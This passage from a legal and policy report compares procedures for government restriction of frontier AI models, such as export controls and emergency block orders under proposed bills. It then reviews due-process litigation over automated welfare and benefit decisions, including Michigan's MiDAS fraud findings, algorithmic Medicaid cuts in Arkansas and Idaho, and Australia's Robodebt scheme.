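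A developer is better protected once it has a licence, because the APA normally requires an agency to give written notice and a chance to comply before withdrawing one. This rule does not apply to wilful violations or where public safety requires faster action, and an agency would surely rely on the safety exception in an AI emergency.

### Export control

Congress exempted export control law from most ordinary review. An "is informed" letter like the one about Fable 5 has no fixed expiry date, and the developer has no right to a hearing before it takes effect. Commerce must offer a formal hearing before it fines an exporter, so a company can get more procedural protection against a fine than against a letter that shuts down its main product. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, objected that the government had used powers never designed for frontier AI, "with no due process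 for the affected company".

Congress made the exemption because decisions about who may receive sensitive goods often involve foreign policy and secret intelligence, and because an export cannot easily be reversed. Those reasons are weaker when a control also cuts off every American user.

The July FRONTIER Act would have given Anthropic access to the evidence and a hearing, but not faster judicial review. Courts can be barred from reviewing a provisional order for 45 days, longer than the 18 days the export controls lasted.

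According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would also make its emergency power the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If an official used export law for that reason, the developer could sue at once. But an official who cited a smaller danger, such as spying by a foreign company, could still use export law and avoid the bill's deadlines and hearings. The developer would then have to prove that the stated reason was a pretext.

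The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, supports a temporary power to restrict models but wants mandatory disclosures, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. Congress would overrule a popular but unlawful order only if a majority were willing to oppose it, so a congressional override could not replace judicial review.

### Fines and the right to a jury

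State officials in California and New York cannot themselves impose fines for safety violations under SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The attorney general has to sue, and the court decides whether the developer broke the law and how much it must pay. Neither act gives the state a special power to stop a model, so the developer can keep selling it during the case. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state with a law of this kind.

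A federal agency that wanted to impose fines itself would have to account for *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024). The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager, of misleading investors, tried the case before its own judge, and imposed a $300,000 penalty. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that Jarkesy was entitled to a jury. The Seventh Amendment protects jury trials in "suits at common law", and the Court found that the SEC's case resembled a common-law fraud suit and that the penalty was meant to punish.

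*Jarkesy* left *Atlas Roofing* (1977) in place. In that earlier case, the Court let an agency impose fines for unsafe workplaces without a jury, because Congress had created new safety duties that common law had never recognised. A duty to test an AI model looks more like those workplace safety duties than like fraud, but a penalty for lying about the results looks more like the fraud penalty in *Jarkesy*.

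Appeals courts disagreed in 2025 about how broadly *Jarkesy* applies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined phone companies for failing to protect customers' location data. A company that refused to pay would get a jury trial if the Justice Department sued. The appeals court in New Orleans cancelled AT&T's $57 million fine because it held that a jury trial after the FCC had found the company guilty was too late. Courts in New York and Washington held that the later trial was enough and upheld fines against Verizon and T-Mobile. The Supreme Court agreed in January 2026 to hear the AT&T and Verizon cases.

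The July FRONTIER Act does not depend on the answer, because its civil penalties require a lawsuit. Only the US attorney general could seek the penalties for violating an emergency order, of up to $10 million per violation per day, and would have to sue from the start. State attorneys general who had opted in could also seek the bill's other civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Kill Switch Act may be more open to legal challenge. Roll Call reports that the Department of Homeland Security could itself fine a developer up to $2 million a day for not having a kill switch. The penalty for ignoring a shutdown order could reach $20 million a day.

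Under the FRONTIER Act, a jury could decide whether a developer violated a final order, but the developer could not argue in the penalty case that the order was unlawful. The Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), a case about wartime price controls, because the meat dealers on trial could have challenged the controls earlier in a special court. That reasoning is much weaker for a provisional order, because a developer could face penalties for violating one before any court was allowed to consider its objections.

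*Jarkesy* also does not give developers a jury trial over the block order itself. The case was about money penalties, and judges have traditionally decided without a jury whether to order someone to stop doing something. The Seventh Amendment does not apply in state courts, and in *Nationwide Biweekly* (2020), California's Supreme Court found no right to a jury under the state constitution when the government seeks penalties under two major consumer protection laws. A developer sued under SB 53 might therefore have its case decided by a judge alone.

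### Whether to act first or go to court first

The main reason to let officials act first is speed. An AI system could carry out a cyberattack within hours, and nobody can recall a model's weights once they are public. The Supreme Court has accepted this argument for other dangers. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), it let inspectors close a dangerous mine without a prior hearing. The operator could ask for temporary relief and get an answer within five days, much faster than the hearing in the FRONTIER Act.

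The main reason to make officials go to court first is that they make mistakes and sometimes act for bad reasons. In the Pentagon dispute, a judge who had to approve the designation in advance would probably have asked whether Anthropic could switch off Claude during a military operation, as Emil Michael wrongly believed.

Going to court first need not take long, because federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours and, in an emergency, before hearing from the other side. Congress already uses this design for consumer products. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can ask a federal court to order the seizure of a product it believes is imminently hazardous, or to order other emergency measures.

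A court-first law can also make the government's case much harder to prove. In ordinary review, the judge asks whether the secretary's reasoning was adequate. When the government brings the case, the judge normally decides the facts, and the government must show that its claims are more likely true than not. Under Anthropic's bill, it would have to show an imminent catastrophic risk. The word "risk" is important because a model with a 2% chance of causing a disaster is probably harmless but may still create a serious risk. If the law instead required proof that the model was dangerous, the government would lose many cases in which a cautious person would want the model blocked.

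### A toy calculation

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a model is dangerous. If it is, it causes $1 billion of harm each day it stays online. If it is harmless, blocking it costs $10 million a day. A court needs 10 days to decide whether to allow a block, and it always gets the answer right. Blocking a dangerous model costs nothing. The expected costs are:

- court first, with a 10-day wait: 0.02 × $1 billion × 10 = $200 million
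- order first, with review finished after 60 days: 0.98 × $10 million × 60 = $588 million
- order first, with review finished after 10 days: 0.98 × $10 million × 10 = $98 million

With these figures, acting first is cheaper only if review takes less than about 20 days. The FRONTIER Act does badly by this measure, because 45 days under a provisional order would have an expected cost of $441 million before the court case began. If a judge could issue a restraining order in one day, going to court first would cost only $20 million.

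The result also depends on the chance of danger. Acting first has the lower expected loss once that chance exceeds about 5.7% with a 60-day review, or about 1% with a 10-day review. Nobody can currently estimate such probabilities precisely enough to choose between these designs case by case.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that the court rules wrongly. A deferential judge might uphold a mistaken order, and if that order lasted the full 135 days, the expected cost would be about $1.3 billion. A court that had to approve the block in advance could also make mistakes, such as refusing to stop a dangerous model.

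It also assumes that officials behave the same way under both systems. An official who does not need a judge's approval may act on weaker evidence. If the chance of danger in a typical case fell from 2% to 0.2%, waiting 10 days for a court would cost $20 million, while acting first with a 10-day review would cost almost $100 million. Officials could also threaten an immediate block to win concessions on unrelated matters. Those threats would not appear in a count of orders.

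The calculation also omits considerations that favour acting first. It spreads harm evenly over time, but a single attack on the first day could do most of the damage. It puts a price on deaths, and it assumes that a later block stops all further harm, which would be false if someone had copied the weights. But blocking a harmless model could hurt hospitals and other users far more than the developer, and some of them may rely on it to defend their computers.

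Congress could let an order take effect at once but require a quick decision from someone other than the official who issued it, as aviation law already does. In an emergency, the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an airline immediately by suspending its certificate. The airline has 48 hours to ask a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review whether there is an emergency. The board must answer within five days, and if it finds no emergency, the airline can fly during its appeal. In the toy example, the expected cost of a wrongful block lasting those seven days would be about $69 million, roughly a third of the cost of waiting 10 days for a court.

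## Michigan's automated fraud accusations

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide who had committed benefit fraud. Unlike a developer that receives a block order, which can have lawyers in court within days, thousands of the people accused did not learn of the accusation until the state took their money.

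### From a mismatch to a debt

MiDAS followed fixed rules, which Judge Alice Batchelder described in her dissent in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), a decision of the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan. Some investigations began when a former employer objected to a claim, and the agency accepted these objections without question. Others began when MiDAS compared benefit payments with wage records. The records showed only a person's total earnings for each quarter, so MiDAS divided the total by 13 and used the result as the person's pay for every week. Someone who drew benefits in January and then earned $2,600 from a new job in March would appear to have earned $200 a week throughout the quarter. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged income in much the same way.

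MiDAS then sent a questionnaire, which did not use the word "fraud" or explain what had aroused suspicion. One question asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, but the software ignored the answer "No". Another asked why the claimant had felt entitled to benefits. It offered eight answers, and none of them was that the claimant had qualified. The result depended on that second question:

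| Reply | Result |
|---|---|
| "I needed the money", or someone else had filed the claim or reported for the claimant | Fraud |
| A mistake about pay or how to report it | Overpayment without fraud |
| "Other" | The case left the automatic process |
| No reply within 10 days | Fraud |

The 10 days included the time the letter spent in the post. The US Department of Labor later found that most of the automatic fraud findings resulted from a failure to reply.

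A claimant found to have committed fraud had to repay the benefits and pay a penalty of four times that amount, plus interest of 1% a month. One letter demanded $7,095 in benefits and $28,380 in penalties. The Associated Press (2017) reported that state law set the penalty, so the agency could not reduce it alone. Ballotpedia's *Unemployment insurance fraud in Michigan* now lists a penalty of 100% for a first case and 150% for a second.

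The finding became final if the claimant did not protest within 30 days. MiDAS could then collect the debt by intercepting the claimant's tax refunds and taking part of their wages. It also searched records going back up to six years, so many of the people it accused had stopped claiming benefits long before.

### How often the findings were wrong

The agency said that errors in the system had led it to wrongly accuse about 40,000 people, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023).

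The best-known error rate, 93%, comes from a state review published in December 2016. The computer had flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. Reviewers checked 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The Associated Press reported that these were cases the computer had decided alone and that the state was still reviewing 28,000 others, so they were not a random sample.

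The error rate in that second group was lower. By May 2017 the agency had reviewed 14,454 of those cases and reversed 6,872, or 47.5% (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). Averaged wages were the reason for 72% of the reversals. In August the agency announced that it had reviewed more than 62,000 cases in which people had not appealed, had reversed about 44,000 of them, and was refunding $20.8 million (WKAR, *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M*, 2017). For the fraud findings as a whole, about 70% is therefore a better estimate of the error rate than 93%.

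Some people may have been overpaid even though the agency reversed its fraud findings against them. The agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers did not, so a reversal could mean only that the agency could not prove its accusation. But an agency needs that proof before it accuses anyone of fraud, and in most of these cases it did not have it.

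### Why the right of appeal failed

Michigan law provided a full merits appeal. A claimant could ask the agency to reconsider, then go to an administrative law judge, an appeals commission and finally a state court. The state's Auditor General found that only 8% of the fraud findings were upheld on appeal, according to Michigan Public (2016).

Most people never got that far. The agency posted many notices to online accounts that former claimants no longer checked, and mailed others to old addresses. The post office returned thousands of letters, and nobody at the agency followed up. Even people who received the decision might not have understood it, because it came as three letters in separate envelopes, none of which mentioned the others. The letters gave a telephone number for questions, but auditors found that staff had left more than 90% of the calls unanswered.

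Claimants who reached a hearing often did not know what evidence they had to answer, because they could not see the agency's file. The agency began privately sending its reasons to the administrative law judges. When some judges objected, the agency removed them from the fraud cases.

Grant Bauserman's case shows that even a prompt appeal might not stop a seizure. In December 2014 the agency accused him of fraud and demanded $19,910. He protested on time through its website, but the hearing office sent his case back to the agency, which took his tax refund in June 2015 before reviewing his evidence. That September the agency admitted he had been entitled to his benefits, and it later returned his money.

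### When the time to sue began

Bauserman sued the agency in a state court on 9 September 2015, seeking to represent everyone in his position. Michigan allows six months to bring such a claim against the state, and the agency argued that he was too late because the six months had begun with its December notices. The state's Court of Appeals agreed in 2017. By that count, his deadline was 3 June 2015, 13 days before the agency took anything from him.

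Michigan's Supreme Court reversed that ruling in 2019, holding that the six months began when the agency first took a person's property. Under that rule, the claims of Bauserman and Teddy Broe were on time, but a third claimant, Karl Williams, was still too late. Broe had missed the agency's notices because he no longer used his online account. The Michigan Court of Appeals (2020) noted that Chief Justice Bridget McCormack doubted that such a strict deadline should apply to a due process claim.

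The ruling also excluded most of the people MiDAS had accused. Only those who first lost property on or after 9 March 2015, six months before Bauserman sued, could share in the eventual settlement. The others could get refunds through the agency's own review, but no compensation from the settlement for a bankruptcy or an eviction.

### Damages under the state constitution

The agency then argued that Michigan's constitution did not let people claim damages for a denial of due process. Four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices rejected this argument in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). Justice Megan Cavanagh wrote that a right without a remedy is not really a right. Under the ruling, people can claim damages from the state for a breach of its constitution unless the constitution gives another branch of government the job of enforcing the right, or another branch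 has already provided an adequate remedy.

The agency considered the benefits appeal an adequate remedy. The majority replied that the appeal was for disputing benefits decisions, whereas Bauserman complained that the state had seized property without a fair procedure. Justice David Viviano dissented, arguing that courts may order officials to stop violating the constitution but that only the legislature can create a right to damages.

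The majority's reasoning fits this case well, because a refund does not make up for losing a home while the money was missing. But it is unclear how far the reasoning applies to other cases, because Justice Elizabeth Welch, who supplied the fourth vote, would allow damages only for breaches of the constitution's Declaration of Rights, which includes due process. She also thought that a refund or a better procedure might be an adequate remedy in other cases.

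Few claimants elsewhere can rely on such a rule. Weeks earlier, the US Supreme Court had "all but eliminated" similar claims under the federal constitution, according to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch* (2022).

Michigan agreed to settle for $20 million in October 2022, three months after the ruling. The justices had only assumed that the claimants' allegations were true, and there was no trial because the case settled.

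### What the claimants received

A judge approved the settlement in January 2024. According to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024), 8,205 people were eligible but only 3,206 filed claims. After legal fees and other costs, about $13.2 million remained for those who filed, an average of roughly $4,100 each.

Each claimant received an award for economic losses. MIRS reported that these awards averaged $1,923, but the $5 million total it gave works out to about $1,560 each. Every claimant also received $1,139. Another 969 awards, averaging $4,131, went to people who had suffered hardships such as bankruptcy or eviction. One of the claimants' lawyers said every eligible member would get back more than the state had seized.

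The same agency later settled a separate class action for about $55 million. According to Legal Reader, about $34 million was left after costs for 23,212 people, or about $1,460 each.

### The officials' immunity

Patti Cahoo and other claimants sued individual officials and contractors in federal court in 2017. They relied on section 1983, a federal statute that allows damages claims against people who violate constitutional rights while acting for a state. Qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law.

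The Sixth Circuit denied the officials immunity in 2019. Cahoo's complaint alleged that MiDAS had cut off benefits and seized money without a prior hearing. *Goldberg v. Kelly* had clearly forbidden this for welfare benefits, and the court held that using a computer made no difference.

The claims looked weaker after the parties exchanged evidence. The trial judge, David Lawson, refused to allow a class action, partly because the claims depended on whether each person had actually received notice. The four remaining claimants had all stopped drawing benefits before MiDAS accused them, and the agency had waited months or years after its notices before collecting the debts. In June 2023 the Sixth Circuit voted two to one to grant immunity to Sharon Moffett-Massey, the agency's former director, and Stephen Geskey, who had led its policy unit. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton called MiDAS "difficult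 to defend as a matter of policy", but he found no earlier case in which a court had clearly condemned forms sent so long before the state took any money.

Both *Bauserman* and the 2023 *Cahoo* ruling treated the seizure, rather than the fraud finding, as the moment when a claimant lost property. This gave the claimants in *Bauserman* longer to sue, but it helped the officials in *Cahoo* because notices sent after the fraud finding still counted as notice before the loss.

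Batchelder argued in her dissent that the loss occurred when MiDAS found a person guilty and imposed the penalty, so the claimants should have had a fair hearing before then. Her account is closer to what the claimants experienced. Cahoo, for example, discovered her debt of more than $34,000 on a credit report while preparing to file for bankruptcy. The majority accepted that the agency might have mishandled undelivered mail, but nobody had offered evidence that Moffett-Massey or Geskey was responsible.

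Suing individuals over software that many teams built has a serious weakness, because each official can blame a part of the system that someone else ran. One team writes the forms, another handles the mail and a third collects the debts. The majority also did not decide whether the forms violated the Constitution, so an official who later used similar forms could again argue that no court had clearly prohibited them.

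### The contractors

Contractors cannot claim qualified immunity. In *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (2021), Judge Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan refused to dismiss the claims against two companies, FAST and CSG. He found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that each had helped cause the violations.

FAST, which had built the system and its letter templates, argued that it had merely followed the agency's instructions in good faith. Lawson answered that this defence protects a company relying on an apparently valid law, but Michigan law at the time required the agency to "designate representatives" to examine claims. FAST had also promised in its contract that the system would comply with state and federal law.

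CSG had advised the agency and managed the project. It drafted the specification, which required software that could decide every type of issue "without staff intervention". It also recommended averaging wages when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied reliable figures. CSG had urged the agency to state plainly on the questionnaire that the inquiry concerned fraud, but the agency ignored this advice. Lawson still thought a jury could find CSG partly responsible, because it was foreseeable that the agency would follow most of its expert's recommendations.

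In 2020, Lawson dismissed the claim against a third contractor, SAS Institute, for lack of jurisdiction. The claims against FAST and CSG were still pending in June 2023. In January 2024, MIRS reported that a federal lawsuit it did not name had recently settled. This may have been Cahoo's.

Under the 2021 ruling, companies that sell decision software to governments could owe damages even when the officials who ordered the software do not. This gives the companies a reason to question an unlawful specification.

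### Stopping the system

The agency turned off the automatic fraud findings in August 2015, before the claims for damages were brought, after staff warned Moffett-Massey that the system was producing too many of them. Another lawsuit, *Zynda v. Arwood*, had begun that April, and the agency agreed in a settlement to stop using MiDAS to make fraud findings automatically. In September, the US Department of Labor told the agency that claimants must be able to rebut an allegation before any finding of fraud, and that an automated system may not make the finding.

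### Home care in Arkansas and Idaho

People who lose home care cannot wait years for damages, so claimants in Arkansas and Idaho asked courts to stop the cuts.

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of care disabled people would receive through Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. The state then replaced the nurses' judgment with an algorithm. The claimants in the Arkansas Supreme Court case *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017) said this had cut their hours by an average of 43%. The litigation revealed that the software had mishandled cerebral palsy, which one of the claimants, Bradley Ledgerwood, has. The affected people could hardly have found this error from their letters.

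The Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting the claimants. In May 2018 a trial judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the state from using the algorithm because the state had not given the public proper notice before adopting it. The state then issued an emergency rule that let it keep using the algorithm. Griffen held the department in contempt, but the Supreme Court overturned that finding 5–2 in April 2019, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Griffen's order concerned how the state had adopted the algorithm, so the state could keep the same algorithm by adopting it again.

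Arkansas later switched to a different system, which found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care. In *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, lawyers who had fought the first algorithm say that many people lost care immediately, with no chance to appeal first. Unlike the accusations against Cahoo, these decisions cut off benefits people were already receiving, which is much closer to what *Goldberg* prohibited.

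The claimants in Idaho won more lasting changes. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities challenged a formula that had reduced their Medicaid budgets. The state had sent them letters with the new amounts but no explanation. Officials refused to reveal the formula, calling it a trade secret, and the claimants had to sue to obtain it. In 2015 the Ninth Circuit upheld an order blocking the cuts until the state sent notices with proper reasons.

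Access to the formula also let the claimants' experts test it, and they found that the state had discarded much of its historical data as unusable and built the formula from the rest. In 2016 Judge B. Lynn Winmill held that the formula was so unreliable that using it violated due process. He required the state to correct it and test it regularly. He also held that people needed access to the assessment materials behind their budgets, clear standards for appeals, and help if they could not appeal alone. In a settlement approved in 2017, Idaho agreed to involve the claimants in developing a new system and to maintain their budgets in the meantime.

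## Australia's automated welfare debts

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government claimed money back from current and former welfare recipients under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. It calculated the debts by averaging people's income, much as Michigan's MiDAS software did. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Hundreds of people appealed to a tribunal and won, but the scheme continued for years.

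### How averaging created a debt

People on Australian benefits report their earnings every fortnight to Centrelink, the welfare agency run by the Department of Human Services, and their payment for that fortnight depends on what they earned in it. The tax office often had only a total for the year. The Commonwealth of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), filed in a later test case, describes how the department used those totals from 2017:

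1. The department multiplied a person's yearly earnings by the share of the year the person had spent on benefits, and compared the result with the income the person had reported.
2. If the figures differed, it wrote to the person's last known address and asked for an explanation.
3. If nobody replied within 28 days, an official divided the earnings evenly among the fortnights of the job and recalculated each benefit payment.
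4. If this produced a debt of more than A$50, the official checked the person's file and tried twice to telephone.
5. If the difference remained unexplained, the official treated the average as accurate enough to prove a debt, and could add a penalty because the person had not supplied information.

The process was only partly automated, but the officials had little to decide. Under their instructions, they could rely on the fortnightly income a person had originally reported only if they could verify it in a conversation with that person.

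A simplified example shows how someone who had reported everything correctly could end up in debt. Suppose a person earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights on benefits with no earnings. The tax record shows one total, A$26,000, for the whole year. Benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight. The calculation is then:

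- average income: A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight
- supposed overpayment: (A$1,000 − A$150) × 0.5 = A$425 a fortnight
- false debt: A$425 × 13 = A$5,525

A 10% penalty would add another A$552.50. The person actually owes nothing.

Averaging can also produce errors in the other direction. Under the same rules, someone on benefits all year who earned A$300 every second fortnight would lose A$75 of benefit in each of those fortnights. Their average income of A$150 a fortnight would imply no reduction at all, so by the department's own method it had underpaid them. But officials continued with a case only when they found a debt, so they did not act on errors of this kind.

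Students were especially exposed. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher who analysed the scheme's data for a public inquiry, explained in Austaxpolicy that the tax year and the academic year do not coincide. A student who worked full-time until classes began would have wages and benefits in the same tax year.

### Why the debts were unlawful

Since July 2010, the Social Security Act had required Centrelink to apply its income tests fortnight by fortnight. A debt arose only if someone had received a payment they were not entitled to, so the government needed evidence of what the person had earned in the relevant fortnight. A yearly average is not evidence of that for someone with irregular work. A person's failure to answer a letter doesn't show what they earned either, so the government could not make up for missing evidence by requiring recipients to disprove the debt.

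The law does not forbid all income averaging. The Federal Court's 2021 declarations cover debts that relied solely on tax data, without other evidence that the person was likely to have earned a steady amount. Averaging might therefore be lawful for someone on a salary with fixed hours.

Officials knew about the problem before the scheme began. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes the inquiry's account of their response. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015, officials told the minister, Scott Morrison, that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and said that no legislation was needed. The government expected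 the package that included the proposal to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concluded that Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, intentionally misled officials at Social Services while they were preparing the proposal. It found no corrupt conduct by Morrison. The earlier inquiry had found that he allowed Cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why the legal advice had apparently changed.

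### Why tribunal rulings did not stop the scheme

People who disputed a debt could bring a merits appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The Canberra Times reported that the inquiry counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt based on averaging was accurate, and 114 in which it accepted averaging. In those 114 cases, the tribunal had not considered the relevant legislation. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, did consider it, and ruled in March 2017 that the method was unlawful. He reached the same conclusion in four more cases that year.

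Each ruling settled only one person's debt, so the department could cancel that debt and keep using averaging against everyone else. The tribunal's first tier heard cases in private and did not publish its decisions, so other recipients could not find Carney's reasoning. The department did not appeal his rulings or similar ones that followed. An appeal would have gone to the second tier, where decisions were public, and from there the case could have reached the Federal Court, whose reading of the act would have applied to every debt.

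The tribunal also heard very few of the cases, making 545 rulings, or about one for every 800 people with an unlawful debt. Individual appeals therefore gave the government almost no financial reason to stop claiming the debts. The average debt was about A$4,070, so 431 losses would have cost it roughly A$1.8 million, a thousandth of what it was claiming.

Some senior staff did not keep up with the tribunal's rulings. The New Daily (2023) reported that the manager of the department's appeals branch told the inquiry she had not read a key 2017 decision. She said that even a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. Even if that is true, the branch did not need to read every decision to notice that the tribunal kept rejecting the method behind a major government programme.

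The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, might have stopped the scheme in 2017, but concluded in April of that year that it was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation. The Commission did not refer her or Withnell for prosecution, because key admissions they had made to it could not be used as evidence in a criminal court.

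The department also avoided a ruling when a claimant reached the Federal Court. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) describes emails about an early test case in which the department chose to recalculate a woman's debt from her actual income instead of letting the case go ahead. A former manager told the inquiry that the department had still considered averaging valid. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, asked him why the department had not defended that view in court if it was so confident.

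### The Amato case

Deanna Amato, who worked in local government, brought the case that finally produced a court order. She had received a student benefit in 2012 while working part of the time at a café. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) says that Centrelink sent eight letters to an address she had left. She was no longer receiving benefits, so she had no duty to update it. Centrelink decided that she owed A$2,754, which included almost everything it had paid her for the period. She learned of the debt only when Centrelink took her whole tax refund of A$1,709.87.

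After Amato sued, Centrelink used its legal powers to find out her actual earnings from her former employer and her bank, which it could have done before claiming a debt. It then calculated that she had been overpaid A$1.48.

The case continued after the rest of the debt was cancelled, because Amato also wanted interest on the refund and her lawyers pressed for a ruling on averaging, penalties and the seizure of tax refunds. On 19 November 2019 the department said it would no longer raise debts based on averaging alone. Six days later the government conceded that the debt, the penalty and the seizure were unlawful, and it agreed to pay her A$92 in interest. The court made orders on 27 November with both sides' consent. Information Age quotes the orders' conclusion that the finding of a debt was "irrational, in the requisite legal sense".

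The orders decided only Amato's case, and the court never heard full argument. But the government had publicly conceded that averaging gave it no legal basis for her debt, and its reasons applied to hundreds of thousands of other debts.

### Refunds and two settlements

A class action led by Katherine Prygodicz had begun on 19 November. It put the whole A$751 million at stake, which no individual appeal could do. The government admitted that averaging did not justify the debts, but argued that it could keep the money if a proper calculation showed that the person owed it. In May 2020 it gave up that position in practice by announcing that it would refund everyone who had paid a debt based wholly or partly on averaging. Refunds began that July.

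The parties settled on 16 November 2020, the day the trial was due to start. The government agreed to pay A$112 million, including legal costs, on top of the refunds, mainly to compensate people for the time they went without their money. About 394,000 people were eligible, so the average payment was at most about A$260. Another 202,000 members of the class received nothing, largely because the government had calculated their debts from payslips or bank statements they had provided. They still lost the right to sue over the same events unless they left the class.

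When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021, he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. He thought it was more likely a massive blunder than a conspiracy. The government elected in 2022 set up the inquiry, a Royal Commission, which reported in July 2023 and released thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not had in 2021.

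Two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked in 2024 for permission to appeal against the settlement after the deadline. They wanted to add a claim for misfeasance in public office. This requires proof that an official acted without legal power, knew this or was recklessly indifferent to it, and knew of or disregarded the likely harm. The government agreed to a second settlement in September 2025, and Justice Jonathan Beach approved it on 23 June 2026. The government must pay up to A$548.5 million more:

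| Purpose | Maximum |
|---|---|
| Compensation, including A$35 million for the company that funded the appeal | A$475 million |
| Running the settlement | A$60 million |
| Legal costs | A$13.5 million |

People from whom the government collected an averaged debt can take A$1,750 without proving any loss, unless their correctly calculated debt was at least as large as the amount collected. People under this exception, and people who never paid, can take A$1,000 if they show that the debt harmed them. Anyone eligible for either payment can instead ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$20,000 for distress and similar harm and up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death.

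About 116,000 people had registered by March 2026. The court expects the fixed payments to be finished by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began. Any compensation left over goes back to the government.

Beach thought the misfeasance claim was strongest for the period from 2017, when the scheme's faults had become well known. But the case settled, so no court has found that any official committed misfeasance.

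### Whether a computer-generated letter is a decision

A tribunal or court normally needs a decision to review. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the judges disagreed about whether a letter produced from a computer template contained a decision.

Joseph Pintarich owed about A$821,000 in tax and A$335,000 in interest, and asked the tax office to cancel the interest. An official typed some details into a template, and the resulting letter went out without the official reading it. The letter said the office would accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43. Pintarich's bank lent him the money based on the letter, and he paid on time. The tax office later told him he still owed most of the interest.

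All three judges thought the letter naturally meant that the lump sum would clear the whole debt. Two of them still ruled for the tax office, holding that a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and then express it. The official had agreed to a payment date but had not yet considered whether to cancel the interest. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair, but thought such cases would be rare.

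Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He thought the usual expectation that a decision involves human thought was becoming "an artefact of the past", since government departments already used software to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the official was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether people outside the agency would understand the result as a decision. An official who signs a dictated letter without checking it has still made a decision, and Kerr saw no reason to treat a template letter differently. He also doubted that such cases would stay rare. The High Court refused to hear an appeal in October 2018 (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

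Kerr's approach suits automated government better, because people can read a letter but cannot know what an official was thinking when it was sent. The majority's test could also harm an agency, since someone facing an automated demand might argue that nobody had decided to make it. But the same argument could leave that person with no decision to appeal.

Robodebt's victims did not face this difficulty, because social security law treats a decision made by an approved computer program as the department secretary's own. Parliament has passed similar provisions for some other agencies, but *Pintarich* leaves the status of a fully automated decision uncertain where no such provision applies.

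### Reforms since the Royal Commission

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a consistent legal framework for automated government services. The framework would give people a clear way to seek review and a plain explanation of how a system works, and it would let independent experts examine the system's rules and algorithms. The commission also recommended that a public body audit these systems. The Australian Government counted 56 recommendations in the commission's report and accepted them all, some only in principle.

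The first change came in October 2024, when the Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old tribunal. The new tribunal must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law or have significant implications for government policy. Its president can send important cases to a special panel, whose guidance other members must take into account. Parliament also revived the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that looks for problems across the system of administrative decisions.

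Under these rules the tribunal would probably have had to publish Carney's first ruling, and recipients' lawyers could have relied on it in 2017. A ruling by the special panel would have made later appeals more likely to succeed. But the department could still have cancelled the debts of those who appealed and kept collecting from everyone else until a court ruled against it.

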